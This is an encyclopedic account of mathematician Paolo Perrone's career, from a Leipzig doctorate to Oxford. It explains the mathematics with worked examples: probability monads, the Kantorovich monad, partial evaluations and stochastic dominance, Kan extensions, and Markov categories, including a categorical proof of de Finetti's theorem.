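# Paolo Perrone: career and work in category theory and probability

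## The doctorate in Leipzig: random elements and distances between distributions (to 2018)

Paolo Perrone is a mathematician who uses category theory, the general theory of structures and the maps between them, to rebuild probability theory. By the end of 2015 Perrone was doing research at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig, and on 19 December 2018 defended a doctoral thesis at Leipzig University. Perrone then did postdoctoral work in North America, partly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and has worked at Oxford since about 2021. The University of Oxford's profile page *Paolo Perrone* lists Perrone as a research associate under the computer scientist Sam Staton, with two projects, one on using this mathematics for safe AI.

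The field, called categorical probability, uses category theory to study probability and statistics. Perrone argues for it on the grounds that the usual theory has become too hard to use. In the abstract of a LUCI Lab seminar talk, *Higher abstraction for probability and statistics* (2024), Perrone complained that the general public understands probability poorly and that even scientists often find it excessively technical. Much of that technicality comes from measure theory, the standard foundation, which requires specifying which sets of outcomes have a probability before computing with them.

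### Categories, monads and two coins

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B can be composed with an arrow from B to C to give an arrow from A to C. Sets and the functions between them form a category. A functor is a map between categories that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and respects composition. For example, one functor sends each set to the set of formal sums of its elements, such as x + y + z, and each function to the operation that applies it term by term.

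Formal sums also give an example of a monad, which Perrone (2019) described in *The Kantorovich Monad*, a guest post on a mathematics blog, as a consistent way of extending spaces with generalised elements. A monad consists of a functor from a category to itself, a unit and a multiplication. The unit places the old space inside the new one, so that the element x becomes the sum whose only term is x. The multiplication flattens nested expressions, so that (x + y) + (z + t) becomes x + y + z + t. "Consistent" means that these operations obey a few laws. For instance, an expression with three levels of brackets flattens to the same sum whichever brackets are removed first.

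The expression 3 + 4 + 5 is a string of symbols until a rule gives it the result 12. An algebra of a monad is a space with such a rule. The result of a one-term expression must be the term itself, and working out the inner brackets first must give the same result as removing them first.

In a probability monad, the formal expressions are mixtures. The functor, usually written P, sends a space X of outcomes to the space PX of probability distributions on X, and Perrone reads the points of PX as "random elements" of X. The unit sends an outcome to the distribution that gives it probability 1. Michèle Giry defined the first probability monad in 1982, building on ideas that F. William Lawvere set out twenty years earlier.

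What the multiplication does is clearest in Perrone's own example. A pocket holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. Each coin is a distribution over heads and tails, so the pocket is a distribution over distributions:

½ (½ Heads + ½ Tails) + ½ (1 Heads + 0 Tails)

Heads has probability ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = ¾, which leaves ¼ for tails. The multiplication is this step from the nested expression to ¾ Heads + ¼ Tails. With it, a probabilist can treat uncertainty about which random process is at work as another layer of brackets.

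The set {Heads, Tails} has no point three quarters of the way to heads, so the mixture remains a formal expression. A mixture of real numbers does have a value, for example ½ · 3 + ½ · 5 = 4. The algebras of a probability monad are the spaces where averages exist in this sense. Since expected values are averages, much of probability theory takes place in these spaces.

### From information theory to the thesis

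Before turning to monads in Leipzig, Perrone worked on a problem from the theory of complex systems with Nihat Ay, who was at the same institute. Their 2015 paper, *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels*, already gives a Leipzig address for Perrone. When several inputs jointly influence an output, the problem is to determine how much of their information about it comes from the inputs singly and how much only from their interaction, or synergy.

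They modelled the system as a Markov kernel, which assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. They defined kernels without synergy as those whose probabilities factor into one part per input, up to a normalising term, and measured a kernel's synergy as its divergence from the nearest such kernel. For two inputs, the total information splits exactly into a single-input part and a synergy part. The standard test is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. The two bits together determine the output, but neither alone helps predict it, so the method counts the full one bit of information as synergy.

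This was already a geometry of probability distributions, and Perrone used Markov kernels again years later, in his Oxford work, as the model for the arrows of Markov categories. The divergence in the paper with Ay compares the probabilities of each outcome without taking into account how far apart the outcomes lie, whereas the thesis starts from that distance.

Perrone submitted the thesis, *Categorical Probability and Stochastic Dominance in Metric Spaces*, on 5 July 2018. IMPRS MiS, the Max Planck research school attached to the institute, lists Jürgen Jost as the advisor. The mathematics grew out of a collaboration with Tobias Fritz, who was also at the Leipzig institute and later moved to the Perimeter Institute in Canada. The thesis introduces probability monads, builds one on metric spaces, extends it to spaces with an order, and ends with a chapter on partial evaluations, which work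 out only part of a formal expression. Fritz and Perrone also published the two middle chapters as papers.

### The Kantorovich monad

A metric space is a set with a distance between any two points. It is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. In a 2005 note, Franck van Breugel defined a probability monad on metric spaces that are either compact, or complete with no two points more than distance 1 apart. This excludes the real line, and with it the bell curve, which spreads over the whole line. In *A Probability Monad as the Colimit of Spaces of Finite Samples*, Fritz and Perrone (2017) constructed the monad on all complete metric spaces and named it after the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich. The arrows between these spaces are the short maps, functions that never increase a distance.

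Without a bound on the space, the distributions themselves must be restricted. Fritz and Perrone include a distribution in PX if the expected distance between two independent random draws from it is finite, as it is for the bell curve. Any other distribution would lie infinitely far from every point of the space, so including it would make some distances in PX infinite. They noted that a theorem by Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin needed the same kind of restriction to be correct.

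PX must itself be a complete metric space, which requires a distance between distributions. Fritz and Perrone use the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total of mass times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into the other. Let p put probability ½ on each of the numbers 0 and 10, and let q put ½ on each of 1 and 12. Moving the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 10 to 12 gives a total of ½ · 1 + ½ · 2 = 1.5. Moving the mass at 0 to 12 and the mass at 10 to 1 gives ½ · 12 + ½ · 9 = 10.5. Every other plan is a mixture of these two, with a total in between, so the distance is 1.5.

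Kantorovich duality gives a second way to compute the number. A short map from the space to the real numbers never stretches a distance, so its expected values under p and q cannot differ by more than the transport cost. The duality theorem states that the largest possible difference equals the minimum transport cost. In the example, the map that leaves every number unchanged attains this maximum, with expected values of 5 and 6.5.

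If two distributions each give a single outcome probability 1, this distance between them equals the distance between the two outcomes. Under many other measures of difference, a distribution concentrated at 0 and one concentrated at 0.001 are completely different, because they do not overlap.

The next step is an approximation result that probabilists already knew. Any finite list of points gives an empirical distribution, in which each entry has equal weight. For example, the list (Heads, Heads, Heads, Tails) gives ¾ Heads + ¼ Tails. Empirical distributions are dense in PX, meaning that they can approximate any distribution in PX as closely as one likes.

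In their proof, Fritz and Perrone move the distribution's mass in steps, each of which changes the distribution only slightly. They first move the far tail to one central point, which is a small change because expected distances are finite. They then move a little more mass so that what remains sits on a compact set, which finitely many small pieces can cover. Next they gather the mass of each piece at one of its points. If no piece is wider than ε, this moves the distribution a distance of at most ε. Finally, they adjust the weights to nearby fractions, which gives the empirical distribution of a list, as does any distribution on finitely many points with fractional weights.

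Fritz and Perrone used this fact to construct PX. For each n, they took the space of lists of n points, ignoring order, and defined the distance between two lists as the average distance between their entries under the best matching. For (0, 10) and (1, 12) that is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 again. The distance between two lists always equals the distance between their distributions, because when all the piles of mass have equal size, splitting them never gives a smaller average distance than the best one-to-one matching. Repeating a list, as when (Heads, Tails) becomes (Heads, Tails, Heads, Tails), doesn't change its frequencies, so the two lists count as the same point. Gluing all the list spaces together along such repetitions and filling in the missing limits gives PX. In categorical terms, PX is a colimit, the universal way of gluing a family of objects along arrows between them.

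The multiplication also comes from lists. If the fair coin is written as (Heads, Tails) and the two-headed one as (Heads, Heads), the pocket is a list of lists, ((Heads, Tails), (Heads, Heads)). Deleting the inner brackets leaves (Heads, Tails, Heads, Heads), which has three heads and one tail. When the inner lists have equal length, deleting the brackets averages their distributions, and lists of different lengths can be made equal by repeating them. Exactly one continuous map on PX extends this operation, and it is the integral that textbooks define using measure theory. The monad laws reduce to the fact that brackets can be deleted in any order.

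Fritz and Perrone still need measure theory to prove that the space they have glued together is the familiar space of probability measures, but not for what comes after. They hoped the approach would make probability more constructive and perhaps easier to implement in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. They also hoped for categorical versions of approximation theorems such as the law of large numbers, which says that averages of repeated trials approach the expected value. In the 2019 blog post, Perrone listed that law as an open question.

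The paper also shows that the algebras are the closed convex subsets of Banach spaces. A Banach space is a vector space in which every vector has a length and which is complete as a metric space. A subset is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The real line and the interval from 0 to 1 are examples, and the rule for evaluating a mixture is integration.

The evaluation rule is an arrow of the category, so it cannot increase distances. If two points a and b are each mixed with a third point c, with a and b given the weight λ, the two formal mixtures differ only in a share λ of their mass. The distance between them is therefore λ times the distance from a to b, and their values can be no further apart than that. This means averaging has to respect the metric much as it does in a vector space with lengths. It is harder to show that every such space sits inside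 a Banach space, and for this step the proof draws on earlier work by Fritz and Valerio Capraro.

### Adding an order

The "stochastic dominance" in the thesis title refers to a familiar question in finance, which is when one gamble is better than another whatever the investor's attitude to risk. *Stochastic order on metric spaces and the ordered Kantorovich monad* (Fritz and Perrone, 2018) starts from a metric space in which some points count as higher than others. A distribution p lies below q if one can turn p into q by moving mass only upwards or leaving it in place. In the earlier example, one distribution lies below the other because the mass at 0 moves up to 1 and the mass at 10 moves up to 12. A certain 5 is neither above nor below an even chance of 0 or 10, because turning either one into the other would mean moving half the mass down. When p lies below q, anyone who prefers higher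 outcomes expects at least as much utility from q.

Finite lists also describe the order between distributions. One distribution lies below another exactly when lists can approximate both as closely as one likes, with each entry of the first list lying below its partner in the second after reordering. This generalises a result of Jimmie Lawson. It was harder to rule out two different distributions each lying below the other, in which case the relation would not be a partial order. Fritz and Perrone did so for spaces they call L-ordered, where the order satisfies a mild compatibility condition with the distance, and Fritz later proved a more general result alone. The algebras of the ordered monad are again closed convex subsets of Banach spaces, now with a closed positive cone, a set of vectors that count as positive and so determine when one point is higher than another.

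With an order in place, the theory can also express inequalities, including the one that defines convex functions. A function is convex when averaging inputs before applying it never gives a larger result than applying it first and then averaging. For example, averaging 0 and 2 and then squaring gives 1, while squaring first and then averaging gives 2. In the ordered setting, convex functions become a type of arrow between algebras. Applying one convex function after another gives a convex function if the second is also increasing, and in this setting that fact becomes composition of arrows. Perrone and Fritz (2018) illustrated this fact in the conference talk *A Kantorovich Monad for Ordered Spaces* with x² − 1, which is convex. Its square is not convex, because the graph has a hump between −1 and 1. The condition fails here because squaring is not increasing on negative numbers.

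## The postdoctoral years: partial evaluations and a textbook (2019 to 2020)

After defending the thesis, Perrone taught a course on category theory at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig in the summer of 2019. By the following spring Perrone had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 20 May 2020, Perrone wrote of being a postdoc there in the mathematician David Spivak's group, in *Introductions*, a chat thread that Fritz (2020) opened for participants in an online workshop. In the acknowledgements of *Kan extensions are partial colimits*, Perrone and Tholen (2021) state that Perrone was at MIT for most of the time of writing, and they thank the Fields Institute, a Canadian mathematics centre, for part of the funding. The paper already gives Perrone's address as Oxford. Walter Tholen works at York University in Toronto, but it is unconfirmed whether Perrone ever held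 a post there.

### Working out part of an expression

Perrone's main subject in these years, partial evaluations, came from the last chapter of the thesis. *Monads, partial evaluations, and rewriting* (Fritz and Perrone, 2018) extended the idea from probability to every monad. For example, adding only the first two numbers in 3 + 4 + 5 gives the partial evaluation 7 + 5. The nested expression (3 + 4) + (5) connects the two sums. Deleting its brackets gives 3 + 4 + 5, and working out what is inside them gives 7 + 5.

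In general, p partially evaluates to q if there is a nested expression that gives p when its brackets are removed and q when its inner expressions are evaluated. The first operation is the monad's multiplication and the second uses the algebra's evaluation rule, so the definition makes sense for any algebra of any monad. Bracketing each term separately leaves the expression unchanged, and bracketing the whole expression gives its total value. Partial evaluation preserves the total because, in an algebra, removing the brackets and then evaluating gives the same result as evaluating the inner expressions first.

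Now take a gamble with four equally likely payoffs, 0, 2, 4 and 6. Grouping them in pairs gives a nested mixture:

½ (½ · 0 + ½ · 2) + ½ (½ · 4 + ½ · 6)

Deleting the brackets returns the original gamble, with probability ¼ for each payoff. Averaging inside the brackets gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 5, an even chance of 1 or 5. Both gambles have mean 3, but averaging reduces the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) from 5 to 4.

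Probabilists would call 1 and 5 conditional expectations. Suppose someone draws the payoff in secret and reveals only whether it belongs to the lower or the upper pair. The expected payoff is then 1 or 5, and before the announcement each is equally likely. For the Kantorovich monad, Fritz and Perrone stated the general theorem that p partially evaluates to q exactly when some random variable with distribution p has a conditional expectation with distribution q. The proof is in the thesis. Partial evaluation preserves the total, and in probability this is the law of total expectation, under which conditional expectations average out to the overall mean.

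The theorem is only about distributions. If one person draws from the four payoffs and another tosses a separate coin for 1 or 5, the two distributions have the relation the theorem describes, but the coin gives no information about the draw. Fritz and Perrone left open whether partial evaluations and conditional expectations correspond one to one, or whether the existence of one only guarantees the existence of the other.

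Reversing the example adds noise. A fair coin moves 1 to 0 or 2, and another moves 5 to 4 or 6, so each value spreads out but keeps the same average. This is why partial evaluation ranks distributions by risk. A risk-averse investor has a concave utility function, meaning that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. The utility of an average is then at least the average of the utilities, so replacing each pair of payoffs with its mean never lowers expected utility. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the original gamble has an expected utility of about 1.47, and the even chance of 1 or 5 has about 1.62.

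The converse also holds, though it is harder to prove. If every concave function has at least as high an expected value under q as under p, then p partially evaluates to q. Economists call this relation second-order stochastic dominance. The order in Fritz and Perrone's earlier paper, which moves mass upwards, could not rank a certain 5 against an even chance of 0 or 10. This order ranks the certain 5 as less risky because the gamble averages to 5.

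Some pairs remain incomparable even when their means agree. Consider a gamble that pays 3 nine times out of ten, and otherwise −3 or 9 with equal chances. Its mean is 3 and its variance is 3.6, lower than that of the four-payoff gamble. The four-payoff gamble cannot partially evaluate to this one, because its payoffs lie between 0 and 6 and no average of them equals 9. Nor can this one partially evaluate to the four-payoff gamble, because partial evaluation never raises the variance. Fritz and Perrone write that a single number can measure how much randomness there is, but not where it is.

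### Do two steps make one?

The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 partially evaluates to 2 + 2, which evaluates to 4. To combine these steps, one replaces each 2 in the second step with the 1 + 1 it came from, giving ((1 + 1) + (1 + 1)). Deleting the inner brackets leaves (1 + 1 + 1 + 1), a single step from the first sum to 4.

Fritz and Perrone worked on the general question with Carmen Constantin and Brandon Shapiro in a project that began at a 2019 applied category theory school hosted by Oxford's computer science department. In *Partial evaluations and the compositional structure of the bar construction*, Constantin, Fritz and colleagues (2020) showed that the substitution works for a large class of monads. The main requirement is that two nested expressions that match in the middle always fit together into an expression with three levels. The monads of sums and of finite probability distributions both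 meet this requirement.

It fails for some monads, though the four found a counterexample "surprisingly tricky" to construct. They used numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are 0, 1, 2 and so on, as coefficients for a single symbol ∗. In their algebra, every expression has the value ∗, including the empty one. There are then two valid steps:

- ∗ partially evaluates to 2∗. The nested expression is + (∗), with an empty first bracket. Deleting the brackets leaves ∗, while working them out gives ∗ + ∗.
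- 2∗ partially evaluates to √2∗. The nested expression is √2(√2∗). Deleting the brackets gives 2∗, while working out the inside gives √2∗.

No single step leads from ∗ to √2∗. The coefficients in front of the brackets would have to add up to √2, which is not a sum of two nonzero numbers of the form a + b√2 with whole a and b. So there could be only one bracket, √2(r∗), and removing the brackets would have to leave ∗. That requires r = 1/√2, which is not of this form.

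Even when steps can be combined, the result need not be unique. For example, the sum (2 + 2) + (3 + 3) + (3 + 1) leads to 4 + 6 + 4, and (4 + 6) + (4) then leads to 10 + 4. Since order does not matter in a sum, either 4 could be the one added to the 6, so the combined step is either (2 + 2 + 3 + 3) + (3 + 1) or (3 + 1 + 3 + 3) + (2 + 2). If order does matter, as in lists, the combined step is unique, and expressions and their partial evaluations form a category.

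Constantin and colleagues also asked when partial evaluations can be reversed. They always can be when subtraction is available. For example, 12 partially evaluates to 3 + 4 + 5 through the expression (12) − (3 + 4 + 5) + (3) + (4) + (5). Removing the brackets leaves 12 because the other terms cancel, while evaluating each bracket first leaves 3 + 4 + 5 because the 12s cancel. This does not work for probability distributions, since probabilities cannot be negative, and a certain outcome partially evaluates only to itself.

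The paper's title refers to the bar construction, a standard tool that arranges all these expressions into a geometric object. Its points are expressions, its edges are partial evaluations, and its triangles are ways of combining two partial evaluations. For sums, three triangles can fit together as faces of a tetrahedron while no triangle fits the fourth face. The object for sums is therefore not even a quasicategory, a generalised category where composites need not be strictly unique. Constantin and colleagues proved that the construction still satisfies a weaker condition for both sums and distributions, but they did not know whether it has any meaning for probability.

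### The June 2020 workshop

The workshop for which Perrone had written the introduction took place online from 5 to 8 June 2020. The Perimeter Institute's page, *Categorical Probability and Statistics* (2020), lists Fritz and Rory Lucyshyn-Wright as the organisers and credits Perrone with technical support. Perrone also co-signed the announcement, *Categorical Probability and Statistics 2020* (Fritz, Lucyshyn-Wright and Perrone, 2020), and helped make the introductory video tutorials. According to the Perimeter Institute, statisticians, computer scientists and category theorists had looked for a high-level framework for probability largely independently of one another, and the organisers hoped to form one research community. The speakers included Spivak and Oxford's Sam Staton.

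Perrone's own talk, on 6 June, was about probability monads and stochastic dominance. Lawvere was in the audience, and Perrone mentioned afterwards that the L in "L-ordered" spaces stands for Lawvere. One participant asked whether a single theory could cover both the order that moves mass upwards and the order that compares risk. In *Jun 6*, the chat thread about the talk, Perrone (2020) replied that the two can be combined into one order, but that a uniform treatment was still missing. Perrone suspected that Markov categories, whose arrows behave like Markov kernels, might provide one.

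Dario Stein, a doctoral student of Staton's, raised a related question about how partial evaluation connects with other ways of conditioning, since conditional expectation needs a space with averages and {Heads, Tails} has none. Perrone answered that there was probably a connection and that a group including Fritz was already working on it. That autumn the group posted a paper on comparing statistical experiments, which uses partial evaluations.

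At the end of the workshop, Fritz (2020) used *Perspectives and open problems* to ask participants what remained to be done. Perrone posted the first problem, which was whether random variables form a monad in any category.

### Kan extensions

This problem also appears in Perrone's work with Tholen, which he presented in the MIT Categories Seminar on 11 June 2020. The work applies partial evaluation to colimits. A colimit glues a diagram, which is a family of objects with arrows between them, into one object. For example, the real numbers form a category with an arrow from each number to every number at least as large, and the colimit of a finite family in this category is its maximum. The family 3, 8, 5, 1 has the maximum 8. Taking the maximum of the first pair and of the second pair gives the smaller family 8, 5, which has the same maximum.

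The smaller family is an example of a left Kan extension. In general, a left Kan extension starts with a diagram and a functor from its shape to a new shape. At each place in the new shape, it puts the colimit of everything that the functor sends to that place or to a place with an arrow leading there. Saunders Mac Lane, one of the founders of category theory, wrote that "all concepts of category theory are Kan extensions", but they are notoriously hard for newcomers to grasp. A common aid is to think of them as colimits of parts of a diagram, and Perrone and Tholen turned this picture into a theorem.

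They first used a monad whose formal expressions are diagrams. A diagram of diagrams flattens into one large diagram, and any category with all colimits is an algebra of this monad. Its partial evaluations correspond one to one with left Kan extensions, but only those along split opfibrations, a special class of functors. For a split opfibration, the part to glue at each place is just what the functor sends there, as in the example with pairs.

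Perrone and Tholen moved to a second monad to allow all functors between small shapes. Its expressions are presheaves, which they describe as blueprints for colimits. Different diagrams can have the same blueprint, and those that do have the same colimit. One blueprint partially evaluates to another exactly when some diagram with the first blueprint has a left Kan extension whose blueprint is the second. This correspondence is weaker than the earlier one because it concerns only whether a partial evaluation exists.

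The theorem closely resembles the one about conditional expectations. A Kan extension is a partly computed colimit, just as a conditional expectation is a partly computed mean. Blueprints correspond to distributions, and diagrams to random variables. Perrone and Tholen derived the result for blueprints from the simpler one for diagrams, whereas the theorem in probability has a direct proof using measure theory. To adapt the categorical proof to probability, one would want random variables to form a monad, as diagrams do, but Perrone and Tholen wrote that it was still unclear whether random variables can.

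### From lecture notes to textbook

The Leipzig course drew algebraic geometers, topologists, computer scientists, physicists and chemists. Perrone wrote up each lecture after giving it, so that *Notes on Category Theory* (Perrone, 2019) could include the participants' questions and remarks. Readers need linear algebra but nothing more advanced. Each definition comes with an informal interpretation, and the examples range from groups and graphs to prices and probability. An order relation, for instance, becomes a category with an arrow from x to y whenever x ≤ y, and a group becomes a category with a single object and one arrow for each element. Part of the explanation of monads comes from Perrone's thesis.

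Perrone devotes much of the notes to the Yoneda lemma, a basic result which implies that the arrows into an object determine it up to isomorphism. The notes also cover comonads as fully as monads. Reversing all the arrows in the definition of a monad gives the definition of a comonad, and Perrone complained that other authors often overlook comonads for that reason. Perrone left out some topics for length, including string diagrams, in which arrows are drawn as boxes joined by wires.

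The notes became a textbook, *Starting Category Theory*, which World Scientific published in 2024. The publisher aims it at undergraduate and graduate students in mathematics, physics, computer science, statistics and engineering, and at independent learners. It keeps the order of the notes and adds a chapter on monoidal categories, in which one can place objects and arrows side by side as well as one after another. The chapter includes strong and commutative monads, which the publisher describes as essential in current research but "seldom found in other textbooks". Both matter for probability. In a commutative monad, one can combine two formal expressions into a joint one in either order with the same result. For a probability monad, this operation turns the distributions of two separate coins into the joint distribution of two independent flips.

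## Oxford from about 2021: theorems of probability derived from axioms

Perrone moved to Oxford's Department of Computer Science in the winter of 2020–21. *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2020) still lists Perrone at MIT on 2 November 2020, and Perrone and Tholen give an Oxford address early in 2021. The University of Oxford lists Perrone's post under its programming languages theme, the main field of Perrone's supervisor, Sam Staton, who came to Oxford in 2015 according to BCS, the British computing society.

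Staton works on probabilistic programming, in which a statistician writes a model as a program that makes random choices, and a separate algorithm infers from the data which choices could have produced them. Staton's lecture *Programming language foundations for statistics*, partly based on joint work with Perrone and others, uses the example of a quick poll that splits 51 to 49. A program could pick the leader's level of support at random and simulate a hundred voters. A simple algorithm would run it many times, keep only the runs in which the leader got exactly 51 votes, and find the share of those in which the leader's true support was above half. If every level of support was equally likely beforehand, that share is about 58%.

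Programs can also take functions as inputs, and a model may need to choose a random function, such as an unknown curve through data points. In an article for the University of Oxford, Staton explained that this is not possible in standard measure theory, as Robert Aumann proved in 1961. Staton and three co-authors proposed an alternative foundation called quasi-Borel spaces. A theorem that relies on measure theory doesn't automatically carry over to a new foundation, but deriving it from axioms makes it apply to any foundation that satisfies them.

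Perrone's profile page lists two projects, the one on safe AI and Staton's grant BLaSt (Better Languages for Statistics). The European Research Council funded BLaSt from October 2020 to September 2025, and the University of Oxford's *BLaSt* page lists places for three postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives the grant's goals as new programming languages for statistics, new inference methods and new foundations for probability. Perrone worked mainly on the foundations.

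### Copying and discarding

The axioms are those of a Markov category, whose arrows behave like Markov kernels. In the earlier example of a pocket with a fair coin and a two-headed one, picking a coin is an arrow with no input, and flipping it is an arrow from {fair, two-headed} to {Heads, Tails}. Composing the two gives heads with probability ¾, so composition replaces the monad's multiplication as the averaging step. Arrows can also run side by side, independently.

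Every object also has an arrow that copies a value and an arrow that discards it. Copying a value and discarding one of the copies changes nothing, and neither does swapping the two copies. Running an arrow and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. For kernels between finite sets, this means the probabilities of the outputs add up to 1. In string diagrams, copying is a fork in a wire and discarding is a dead end. One proves theorems by redrawing the diagrams according to the rules.

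An arrow is deterministic if running it and copying the output gives the same result as copying the input and running the arrow separately on each copy. A coin flip fails this test because copying the result of one flip gives two heads or two tails, while flipping twice can also give one of each. If heads has probability q, two flips differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so the flip is deterministic only when q is 0 or 1.

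The definition contains no numbers, so it also makes sense without probabilities. In one Markov category, an arrow specifies only which outputs are possible for each input, and every input has at least one. The deterministic arrows are those that allow exactly one output for each input.

Peter Golubtsov proposed a slightly different form of these categories in the 1990s. Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs rediscovered them in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams* (2017) and used them to express conditional independence. Fritz gave them their current name and form in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence and theorems on sufficient statistics* (2019).

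In his first contribution to the framework, Perrone worked with Fritz, Tomáš Gonda of the Perimeter Institute and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel of the University of Strathclyde to connect it to probability monads. A kernel from A to X amounts to an ordinary function from A to PX. They call a Markov category representable if every object X has an object PX such that arrows into X correspond exactly to deterministic arrows into PX. They proved that every representable Markov category comes from a monad on its deterministic arrows. The category of finite sets and kernels is not representable, because a coin can have infinitely many biases and no finite set contains them all.

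### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose someone draws a coin from the pocket and flips it forever. The flips are not independent. The first lands heads with probability ¾, but after one head the probability of another is 5/6, because the first head makes it more likely that the coin is the two-headed one. But the order of the results does not affect their probability. Heads then tails has probability ⅛, the same as tails then heads. An infinite random sequence is exchangeable if rearranging finitely many entries never changes its joint distribution.

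Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable sequence of heads and tails behaves as if someone had first picked a coin at random and then flipped it forever. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to more general outcomes. In symbols, the probability that the first n entries fall in the sets S₁, …, Sₙ is

p(S₁ × … × Sₙ) = ∫ q(S₁) · … · q(Sₙ) μ(dq)

where q is the distribution of a single entry and μ describes the uncertainty about q. For the pocket, μ gives each coin probability ½, and the integral is the average over the two coins.

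The theorem is more surprising for Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. The contents keep changing, yet the sequence of colours is exchangeable. For example, red then blue has probability ½ · ⅓ = 1/6, and so does blue then red. By the theorem, the sequence of colours is indistinguishable from flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. For this urn, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

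De Finetti had a philosophical reason for wanting such a theorem. If probability is a degree of belief, a coin has no true bias to discover, so it is unclear why observed frequencies should guide predictions. Exchangeability expresses only the belief that all the flips are trials of the same phenomenon, but anyone who holds that belief about an endless sequence of flips can reason as if the coin had a true bias.

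The sequence must be infinite. If someone draws both balls without replacement from an urn containing one red and one blue, the two draws are exchangeable but always differ. Two flips of a coin with an unknown bias agree at least half the time, so no such coin can reproduce the draws.

In *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2021), Fritz, Gonda and Perrone proved a version of the theorem for every Markov category that meets three requirements. Conditional probabilities must exist, infinite sequences must form an object, and the category must be representable in a way that respects equality up to events of probability zero.

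The proof starts from the fact that dropping the first entry of an exchangeable sequence leaves its distribution unchanged, because a rearrangement can move any finite group of the remaining entries to the front. By the same argument, one can drop any entries as long as infinitely many remain.

The next step is to predict the first entry from all the later ones. In the pocket example, the later flips show which coin it is. If they are all heads, the first is predicted to be heads with certainty, and if about half are heads, the prediction is an even chance. In general the prediction is a distribution on X, and representability allows it to be treated as a single point of PX that depends deterministically on the later entries. Since the sequence is exchangeable, rearranging the later entries does not change the prediction.

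Dropping one entry from the sequence does not change the prediction either, though this is harder to prove. The joint distribution of the prediction and the sequence it was computed from stays the same when the sequence is rearranged, and therefore also when the sequence loses its first entry. Since the prediction is always the one computed from the original sequence, it must also, with probability 1, be the one computed from the shortened sequence.

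Repeating this shows that the prediction depends only on the entries that remain, however many one drops from the start. Each entry has the predicted distribution given all the entries after it. The entries are therefore independent draws from the prediction, given the prediction, and μ is the prediction's distribution.

The abstract proof also gave a result that Fritz and colleagues had not found in the literature. One can build a new Markov category from any existing one by letting all its arrows depend on an extra parameter. The new category meets the three requirements if the old one does, so the theorem applies there too. In ordinary probability, this means that when an exchangeable distribution depends measurably on a parameter, one can choose μ to depend measurably on it too. Classical versions of the theorem often include a proof that μ is unique, but Fritz and colleagues could not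 derive uniqueness from their axioms.

### Comparing experiments

The earlier paper with Rischel is about when one experiment is more informative than another. Suppose again that someone draws a coin from the pocket and wants to know which coin it is. Two flips are at least as informative as one, because an observer can ignore the second. In general, one experiment is at least as informative as another if some Markov kernel turns the first experiment's results into the second's without depending on the unknown quantity.

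The Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem gives an equivalent test based on observers' beliefs after an experiment. Before any flip, the probability that the coin is two-headed is ½. After one flip, it becomes ⅔ with probability ¾, or 0 with probability ¼. After two flips, it becomes ⅘ with probability ⅝, or 0 with probability ⅜. The beliefs after two flips are more spread out. Averaging the cases at ⅘ with a third of the cases at 0 gives ⅔, so the beliefs after two flips partially evaluate to those after one. By the theorem, the beliefs from one experiment partially evaluate to those from another exactly when the first experiment is at least as informative as the second.

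The standard version assumes that the unknown quantity has a discrete set of possible values. Fritz and colleagues removed this restriction for any fixed prior, the distribution that describes beliefs before the experiment. They also proved a version that covers all priors at once, in which the kernel that converts one experiment's results into the other's may depend on the prior. They showed that there may be no single kernel that works for every prior.

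### Entropy as distance from determinism

In a Markov category, an arrow is either deterministic or not. Perrone's *Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022) made this a matter of degree by adding a divergence, which measures how far apart two arrows are. An arrow's entropy is the divergence of "run it once and copy the output" from "copy the input and run it twice".

Copying one flip of a fair coin gives two heads or two tails, each with probability ½. Flipping twice gives each of the four combinations probability ¼. Relative entropy, the most common divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, weighted by the first distribution. Here the ratio is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2 for both results of copying, so the relative entropy is 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2. This equals the coin's Shannon entropy, the standard measure of its randomness. In the reverse order the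 divergence would be infinite, because two flips can give one head and one tail, which has probability zero under copying.

The same calculation works for any distribution on a finite set. If an outcome x has probability p(x), copying produces the pair (x, x) with probability p(x), while two separate runs produce it with probability p(x)². The ratio of the first probability to the second is 1/p(x), and the average of its logarithm is Shannon's formula.

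Other divergences give other known measures. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, leads to the Gini–Simpson index. This index is the probability that two independent draws differ, which is ½ for a fair coin. Ecologists use it to measure diversity, with species as the outcomes. For any choice of divergence, the axioms imply that processing an output deterministically cannot increase its entropy.

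The definition works less well for continuous distributions. Two independent draws from a bell curve are almost never equal, so every bell curve, however narrow, has infinite entropy when measured with relative entropy. Perrone attributed this to the use of measurable spaces, which have no notion of distance between outcomes, and suggested a more geometric approach.

### What the axioms save, and what they leave to measure theory

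Perrone named the treatment of symmetry as one of the main advantages of Markov categories in the abstract of a May 2023 talk at Oxford's statistics department (circulated by Dau, 2023, in *OxCSML seminar this Friday*). In *A category-theoretic proof of the ergodic decomposition theorem*, Moss and Perrone (2022) treated symmetry under the passage of time, rather than the symmetry under rearrangement that de Finetti's theorem concerns. They proved that every distribution that a deterministic dynamical system leaves unchanged is a mixture of ergodic distributions, which give each invariant set of states probability 0 or 1.

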